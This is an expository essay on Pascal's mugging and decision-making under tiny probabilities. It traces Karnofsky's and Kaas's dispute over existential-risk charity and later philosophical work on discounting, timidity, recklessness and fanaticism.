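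They disagree about where the prior comes from. Karnofsky based his on life experience, meaning your sense of how much good your own actions have done. That is a better reason to give larger claims less credence than wanting to refuse the mugger, but it doesn't determine how fast credence should fall. He admitted that nobody knows whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. Even BeerAdvocate's choice of ten imaginary reviews had no formal justification, and he recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it weakened its prior. He trusted his intuitions about rough estimates more than the formula, and said he would keep them even if the formula turned out to be flawed.

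### The Singularity Institute

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on the blog that he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors but was open to changing his mind. Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons in a long LessWrong post that May. Supporters often told him that even if the Institute's arguments were weak and its staff less capable than one would like, its goal was so important that a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred to his 2011 argument against it. He also noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the Institute rejected the supporters' argument too.

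Most of the post criticizes the Institute's approach on grounds unrelated to tiny probabilities. The Institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals friendly to people. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that switching on such an AI would end in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. He thought it safer to build tools that work like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

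Karnofsky concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and would raise it if it had any. This objection doesn't depend on the prior. If a donation is more likely to do harm than good, a larger number of future lives makes the donation worse. But he called reducing existential risk in general a relatively high-potential cause. He suggested that donors who wanted to support it put their money in a fund until they found a better organisation.

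### Testing the normal prior

In 2013, MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) paid for Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to the 2011 argument. Kaas accepted that rough estimates need adjusting, but concluded that the adjustment would make the best existential risk charities a bad choice only if the prior probability of a large impact were extremely low.

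Under a normal prior, an impact 10 standard deviations above the average is about 10^22 times less probable than an average one. Kaas imagines a coin that always lands heads if humanity could have a vast future that we can protect, and is fair otherwise. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. But if protecting that future would be an action 1,000 standard deviations above the average, someone with a normal prior would need about 721,000.

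The normal prior also conflicts with what has already happened. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity's chance of being more than seven standard deviations above the median is one in hundreds of billions. Shulman also made a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some past efforts, such as tracking asteroids, were immensely cost-effective. The normal prior implies that almost certainly no charity is that cost-effective, from which it would follow that humanity is doomed.

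Karnofsky replied to such objections that every model is a simplification and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications. He also thought his conclusions would hold for a log-normal prior. To check this, we can assume a log-normal prior with a median of 1, and that both the impact of actions and the errors in estimates typically vary by a factor of three. In logarithms this is the same calculation as before, with equal weight on the estimate and the prior, and an estimate of X is adjusted to about 1.35 × √X. With a power-law prior, where the chance of an impact of at least X falls in proportion to X^(−1.5), adjusting for the same errors reduces every large estimate to about 30% of its size.

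| Estimate | Normal prior, error as large as the estimate | Log-normal prior, error of a factor of three | Power-law prior, error of a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 14 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 135 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,350 | 300,000 |

With heavy tails, then, a larger estimate of the same quality always counts for more. Karnofsky's milder point, that rough estimates deserve a large discount, still holds. The power law leaves only one two-hundredth of the estimate if errors of a factor of ten are typical, and less than a billionth if errors of a factor of 100 are typical. Many estimates about existential risk are at least as rough as the second case. If the mugger's claim could be wrong by a factor as large as the number he names, its adjusted value goes back to the average for all actions, whatever the number is.

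Kaas used a power law with the same exponent to compare two kinds of charity. Suppose the least effective charity saves 10 lives per million dollars. The chance that a random charity saves at least 1,000 is then one in a thousand, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is one in a million. If we multiply each threshold by its chance, international aid at 1,000 lives is only ten times ahead of existential risk reduction at 100,000. The evidence for existential risk reduction therefore has to be ten times stronger. Kaas thought this quite possible, since most charities are not trying to have an enormous impact. Ordinary evidence can overcome very long odds. If you meet an acquaintance in a foreign country, the prior odds against it being her may be billions to one, and you still recognise her.

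This comparison works only because the tail falls fast enough. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it falls more slowly, as it does with a complexity penalty, the expected impact of a random action is infinite. Kaas listed the known remedies, including bounded utility and the leverage penalty, without settling on one. Like the critics of dogmatic priors, he wanted a justification for any prior that falls so fast.

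Kaas also warned against applying the discount twice. Karnofsky's formula assumes that the person who made the estimate has not already lowered it because it looked too good to be true. If they have, a reader who applies the formula lowers it too far.

### The figures behind the dispute

Kaas used asteroids as an example of a risk with good data. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every hundred million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Preventing such an impact for a century would save about 10,000 of the people now alive in expectation. The surveys that ruled out an imminent impact cost about $100 million, or about $10,000 per life saved, compared with about $1,000 for international aid. On these figures, asteroid surveys do more good per dollar than aid only if humanity's whole future is worth more than ten times as much as everyone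 now living.

For AI, Kaas used an estimate by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, who calculated that a dollar of research on AI risk saves eight lives in expectation. He worked out that a donor who prefers international aid, even one who counts only people now alive, has to think this estimate has less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But he treated the estimate as either right or worthless, which is the kind of fixed discount that Karnofsky distrusted. If the estimate is instead a product of guesses with errors at every step, the true figure could be lower by any amount.

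The comments discussed Salamon's estimate, which multiplied four guesses to get nearly 8%: an 80% chance that someone eventually builds superhuman AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone without safeguards, a 40% chance that people succeed in creating the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they succeed. Yudkowsky said that people start internet companies on odds like these. A critic replied that, for a donor, the last figure has to be the organisation's own chance of making the difference, and he doubted that any donor could put that at 30%. His objection was fair, because only the 30% depends on the organisation.

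### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied under the post that he had never held the view Kaas was refuting. He agreed that the adjustment does not defeat the case for existential risk charity in general. He thought it does defeat the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can make an impact. By his account, he and Kaas differed only on how strong that argument needs to be and whether MIRI's was strong enough.

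He also explained that his prior was about how good an action is compared with the alternatives, not how many lives it saves. Suppose action A seems to have a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, and action B a 50% chance of saving one. By these estimates, A is better by a factor of 2 × 10^20. The comparison could be wrong because the estimate of A's chance is too high, but also because B does more good than anyone has counted, as Nick Beckstead had already suggested. Someone whose life you save may contribute to economic growth or better government, and so slightly affect everyone who lives later.

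Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the settlement of space by a month, so saving one of its people brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. A year's delay loses about as much value as a one in several billion chance of extinction. Spending $1,000 to save a life therefore does as much for the long future as reducing extinction risk by one in billions of billions. A billion-dollar programme against extinction could do as much good per dollar with only a one in trillions chance of success. The estimate counts only the effect on speed, and Kaas agreed with Beckstead that, once we count the other effects, the gap between the two kinds of charity is no longer astronomical.

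Karnofsky denied that a very low prior must be a mistake. If you say you will pick a random whole number up to 10^100, he gives some number a probability of 10^−100 or less. If you then tell him that this number came up, he believes you. Your word is strong evidence because somebody who invented a result would be very unlikely to invent that particular number. This answers Kaas's charge that such priors are absurdly confident, but it doesn't help with the mugger, whose word is not strong evidence.

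### His later view

The dispute over tiny probabilities became less central to Karnofsky's view of AI. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with most MIRI supporters was over how to handle cases like Pascal's mugging. He still referred readers to his 2012 post for why he had rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success was enough. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and had made the risks from advanced AI one of its priorities.

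He could take those risks seriously without giving up the 2011 argument. In the 2012 post he wrote that he would find the Institute's case strong if the only objections were the common doubts he listed, such as how soon anyone would build a superhuman AI and how powerful it would be. But he had three objections of his own: that a "friendly" AI would still be dangerous, that tools would be safer, and that the Institute's scenario was too specific to be likely. All three concern how AI will work, so evidence can weaken them, and by his formula a well-supported estimate needs little adjustment.

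## Later proofs about ignoring tiny probabilities

Karnofsky's formula hardly changes an estimate that rests on good evidence, so a donor can still have a well-supported but tiny chance of doing enormous good. The simplest way to refuse such a gamble is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Yudkowsky wondered in 2007 whether he refused to pay the mugger because of a habit like this. Posts on LessWrong in October and November 2009 developed the idea into advice about when not to use expected utility.

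The rule of ignoring tiny probabilities is much older than Pascal's mugging. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who described the St. Petersburg game in 1713, wrote in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a version of the rule in 2014, and Bradley Monton, who named it Nicolausian discounting, did so in 2019. If the threshold is one in a billion, Bostrom's Pascal treats the 10^−16 chance that the mugger will keep his promise as zero, and he keeps his wallet however much the mugger offers.

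### How outcomes slip under a threshold

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the result of ignoring tiny probabilities depends on how finely you divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose someone offers you a 50% chance of ten more years of happy life. If those ten years count as one outcome, you should accept. But they could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below one in a billion. If each way counts as a separate outcome, you ignore them all, and the offer has no value.

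Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Suppose a factory runs a process 1,000 times a day, and each run has a one in ten million chance of killing a worker. A manager who ignores chances below one in a million would ignore the risk from each run. Over ten years, the factory runs the process 3.65 million times, and the chance of at least one death is about 31%. The manager could treat the ten years as a single decision, but then the rule needs a way to determine which choices to group together.

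Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when we think about a decision as part of a whole series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we always choose the option with the highest expected value. This is a good reason for the manager to count the risk of each run, but a weaker reason to pay muggers, since nobody could accept enough offers like Pascal's to expect one to succeed.

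Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. It sets an outcome aside if the chance of doing at least that well, or the chance of doing at least that badly, is below the threshold. You then rank gambles by the expected value of what remains, and use the extreme outcomes only to break ties. The many versions of ten happy years now count, because together they have a 50% chance, but the rule still sets aside the mugger's promise.

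Tail discounting doesn't help the factory manager, who still sees no danger in any single run. It also gives the threshold far too much importance. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, no number of lives at a probability just below that is better than a single life at a probability just above it. And the rule does nothing to limit gambling above the threshold. If value has no upper limit, then for any sure good, however large, there is a bigger one that ranks higher under the rule at a probability of 0.000011.

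The effect of a threshold on existential risk spending depends on which probability it applies to. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and that a donation would lower this by Bostrom's 10^−20. If the threshold applies to the donor's chance of making the difference, the donation counts for nothing. If it applies to outcomes, as in tail discounting, the donation counts in full, because extinction at 10% is too likely to fall in the tail. The rule then ignores only improbable futures, such as a universe full of computer minds for someone who gives that a one in a trillion chance.

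Applying the threshold to each person's chance of making the difference, which seems the natural way to resist Bostrom, repeats the factory manager's mistake. Suppose ten million people could together buy a one in a thousand chance of saving everybody. Each person's chance of making the difference is then 10^−10, so with a threshold of one in a billion, each of them can ignore it, and nobody gives. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes Petra Kosonen's view that discounting small probabilities protects us from Pascal's mugging but doesn't remove the case for giving priority to the far future.

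### Fifty thousand trades

The paradox in Beckstead and Thomas's title arises without any threshold. You are on your deathbed, and God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999. When you accept, he offers 100 years with 0.999 times that probability, and so on.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
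|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

Every trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the prize by ten and takes away only a thousandth of your chance of winning it. But after 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night.

One response is to accept the whole chain, which means preferring some tiny chance of a large enough good to any sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. Another response is to refuse one of the trades. This is timidity, the view that at some point no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other response is to accept each trade but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This gives up transitivity,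 the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. The usual objection is that someone who gives it up can be exploited. After 50,000 trades, she would pay the devil a small fee to get the one-year ticket back, and he could then start again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, but they think it fair to become more confident in it, because their paper raises new problems only for the other two responses.

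### The cost of refusing a trade

A bounded utility function makes a person timid. Suppose a person values years by the earlier formula for lives, u(n) = n/(n + 10^12). She accepts fifteen trades, which give her a 98.5% chance of 10^15 years. She refuses the sixteenth, however many years it offers, because 10^15 years already gives her slightly more than 99.9% of all the utility she could ever have.

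It may seem reasonable to protect a prize that large, so Beckstead and Thomas also consider one that is unlikely to begin with. A raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. With another modification it saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 modifications, it saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and none if it malfunctions. Each modification multiplies the main prize by ten, but saves one fewer life if the machine is activated and malfunctions, which has a probability of 0.1%. For every timid theory, there is some chain of this kind in which the theory has to reject one of the modifications.

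Timid theories also make choices depend on places nobody can affect. The earlier example of people in other galaxies showed this for bounded utility, but Beckstead and Thomas prove it for timid theories in general. Suppose you can create happy lives nearby in one of two ways, and that whether a distant galaxy is inhabited happens to depend on the same chance event:

| | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
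|---|---|---|
| Lives created by option 1 | 10^30 | 0 |
| Lives created by option 2 | 0 | 10^15 |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 10^15 | 0 |
| Total with option 1 | 10^30 + 10^15 | 0 |
| Total with option 2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

Option 1 creates vastly more lives and is 999 times more likely to work. But the person with the utility function u cares about the totals, so she is again choosing between a total of 10^15 for certain and a 99.9% chance of a larger total. She chooses option 2, though she would choose option 1 if the distant galaxy were empty.

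Refusing the devil's trade doesn't protect her from favouring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was horrible and the records were falsified. Its citizens can either modestly benefit everyone alive, which works if the records are true, or benefit a few people, which works only if they are false. If the records are true, the world is already so good that a bounded utility function gives further benefits little weight, so it can favour helping the few.

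The same thing can happen to a donor who wants to reduce existential risk. Suppose she uses u and is 99.99% sure that 10^20 people live in other galaxies. Securing 10^16 future people on Earth then adds about 10^−12 to her total if those people in other galaxies exist and almost 1 if we are alone. Nearly all of her reason to donate comes from the one-in-10,000 chance that we are alone.

### The cost of accepting them all

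Recklessness conflicts with the principle that a gamble can't be better than every one of its possible results, which is hard to give up. A reckless person prefers a 1/2 chance of some large prize x1 to one happy year for certain. She also prefers a 1/4 chance of some larger prize x2 to x1 for certain, a 1/8 chance of x3 to x2, and so on. If she is offered a gamble with a 1/2 chance of x1, a 1/4 chance of x2, a 1/8 chance of x3 and so on without end, she must think it better than any prize it could give her, so whichever prize she wins, she would swap it for another play. The St. Petersburg game has the same effect on someone who maximises expected utility, but Beckstead and Thomas's proof doesn't assume expected utility.

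Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's original wager. However small a chance is, a reckless person prefers it to a sure good if it offers a large enough finite number of years. An infinite number of years is better still, so she must prefer any chance of that too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend almost all their resources looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

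The advice for present decisions may not change much. If anyone can ever achieve infinite value, it will probably be a civilisation that has survived and flourished for a long time, so reducing existential risk promotes both finite and infinite value. But the reasons become very strange, because the main reason to prevent climate change might be to slightly raise the chance that somebody later finds a source of infinite value, and the harm to future generations would hardly matter.

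Beckstead and Thomas add that a timid person who isn't certain of her view may have to act recklessly anyway. Suppose that she and every moral theory she takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that she prefers option A to option B whenever none of those theories ranks A below B and at least one ranks it above. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that her utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one of the theories' functions is unbounded, hers is too.

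One reply, considered earlier, was that the theories measure value on different scales, so nothing fixes the weights. But this proof works with any positive weight. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, similarly concludes that maximising expected value across moral theories leads to fanaticism, and Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, defends the claim in its title. She can still avoid this conclusion by refusing to maximise expected value across theories, for example by following only the theory she thinks most probable.

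### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, looks for a rule that requires taking most good gambles but not the absurd ones. He replaces expected value with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Hardly any decision theorist would object to rejecting dominated options, but on its own the rule seems to settle very few choices. For example, it doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a one in a thousand chance of saving 2,000, because the sure option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save at least two.

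Tarsney's idea is to include everything else of value in the world, since someone who cares about the total is uncertain how large it already is. Let B be the number of good lives apart from those her choice affects, and let t be any total the world might reach. Saving one life brings the world up to t only if B is short of t by one life or less. The gamble does so only if it pays off and B is short by 2,000 or less. The gamble therefore dominates if, for every t,

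1/1,000 × P(B is short of t by up to 2,000) ≥ P(B is short of t by up to 1)

The inequality fails if she knows B exactly. If her uncertainty about B covers many thousands of lives and the probabilities fall off slowly at the extremes, the wider range is about 2,000 times as probable as the narrow one, so the left side is about twice the right. For a distribution with exponential tails, the inequality holds if B typically differs from her best guess by at least about 1,300 lives. It is then irrational for her to decline the gamble.

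Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty, any option with a higher expected value comes to dominate, but that more uncertainty is needed when the advantage comes from a tiny chance of an extreme payoff. The left side of the inequality can't exceed the probability that the gamble pays off. So for the gamble to dominate, B can't be more likely than that to fall in any range as wide as the sure gain. For a 10^−16 chance against one sure life, B has to be spread over at least 10^16 lives.

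The donor in the earlier example has a 10^−7 chance of saving eight billion people. To meet the condition, she must be uncertain about B by at least ten million lives, and nobody knows to within ten million how many people have ever lived. Unless the tails of her uncertainty fall off very fast, she should prefer her 10^−7 chance to saving one life for certain.

Bostrom compared saving a billion lives with reducing existential risk by 10^−20, where the reduction matters if an estimate given a 1% chance is correct. The combined probability is 10^−22. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that B lies within some range of 10^20 lives. Then the probability that B falls within at least one particular stretch of a billion lives in that range must be 10^−13 or more. That is a billion times too high, so she is free to decline.

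This matches how many people feel about these cases. But, oddly, she could lose her obligation to donate if astronomers established how many people live in the rest of the universe, even though nothing about the donation had changed. Stochastic dominance also only permits her to refuse the mugger, and doesn't imply that paying him would be a mistake.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, recommends accepting tiny chances of vast goods without any such limit. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates the choice with a £1,500 donation, which could either buy mosquito nets that will almost certainly save a life or fund research into computer simulations of brains that might let valuable lives continue indefinitely. The research probably aims at something physically impossible, but in the example it has the higher expected value.

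Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept several consequences that are worse than fanaticism. They must turn down attractive trades, and their rankings will depend on remote events that they can't affect, even in ancient Egypt. They will also either rank gambles of the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, someone with the utility function u prefers a coin toss for three lives to one sure life, but prefers 10^13 sure lives to a coin toss for three times as many. A probability threshold avoids this inconsistency but leads to the absurd sensitivity.

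His last argument uses uncertainty about the past, as Tarsney does. If fanaticism is false, some risky option with an enormous possible payoff is no better than some safe one. Now add our uncertainty about how many people lived good lives in the ancient Indus Valley. With enough of this uncertainty, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, so you should choose it. But if archaeologists settled the number, it would add the same fixed amount to both options, and the risky option would again be no better than the safe one. You already know you would reach that conclusion whatever number they found, yet you must now prefer the risky option.

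If this argument succeeds, nobody can object to Bostrom's 10^−20 or refuse the mugger just because the probability is small. A fanatic who wants to refuse the mugger needs something like the leverage penalty.

### Russell's reply

Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the general principles behind these arguments contradict fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas's case against timidity relies on the idea that events in a distant galaxy should never change which local option is better. Russell calls this idea separability and tests it on three lotteries for creating happy lives. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads and also flips a separate bonus coin.

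| Lives created | Bonus heads; first heads on flip 1, 2, 3 … | Bonus tails; first heads on flip 1, 2, 3 … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. W has the same chances of two, four and eight, so it stochastically dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that having W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But in every case, X and Y together create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so the two combinations can't differ in value if only the number of lives matters.

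Russell is unwilling to give up stochastic dominance, so he concludes that either distant events sometimes affect what is best here or something besides the number of lives matters. Strange dependence on distant galaxies is therefore a problem for some other theories as well as timid ones.

Wilkinson's last argument has a similar fault. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than each of their possible results. Suppose you can play one of two such gambles. The prizes in the second are all slightly better than those in the first, but none is as good as playing the first. The second gamble is better because it dominates the first, but whatever prize it gives, you would rather have the first gamble. So the fanatic also makes a choice that she knows she would reject if she learned more, which is Wilkinson's objection to people who reject fanaticism.

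Fanatics can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports Beckstead and Thomas's argument. Russell asks what could justify accepting it but not the full version. One possible answer is that rules for finite sums often fail for infinite ones, as the earlier sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … showed. This is a respectable reason for the restriction, but the restricted principle gives fanaticism less support than the full one seemed to.

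Opponents of fanaticism can keep separability in full by giving each region of the universe its own bounded utility function and adding the results. But this limits how much value a galaxy can add, so that no number of extra lives there makes up for a large loss elsewhere. Russell thinks it premature to be confident in any of the consistent views. He also thinks the question is practical, because we could already take money that would prevent thousands of cases of malaria and spend it on slightly lowering the risk of a catastrophe from AI or a pandemic.

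### Recent work

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023; journal version 2025), Tarsney argues that no theory can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in full generality without giving up one of three principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. The general form of the intuition also covers choices between slightly improving every outcome and shifting a tiny amount of probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one. Such a choice describes spending on existential risk better than a lottery ticket does, because humanity may survive with or without the donation.

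Tarsney can derive only a weak form of fanaticism, and only from much more contentious premises. He doesn't conclude that we must take every long shot, which leaves room for the view that a donor may reasonably choose either the mosquito nets or the long shot.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) challenges one of the main reasons for adopting a bounded utility function. Standard mathematics gives the St. Petersburg game and a half chance of playing it the same infinite expected value. Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … then equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, so an agent with unbounded utility can assign such gambles different expected values.

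Some sums remain indeterminate, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which is positive or negative depending on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the numbers. An agent could face such a sum if its hypotheses alternate between ever larger gains and ever larger losses. Russell's proof also applies to any such number system because it doesn't use expected values. If only the number of lives matters, no way of assigning numbers to gambles can satisfy both stochastic dominance and full separability.

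Ord's method removes a technical argument for bounded utility, but it doesn't change finite calculations like the one that costs Bostrom's Pascal his wallet.
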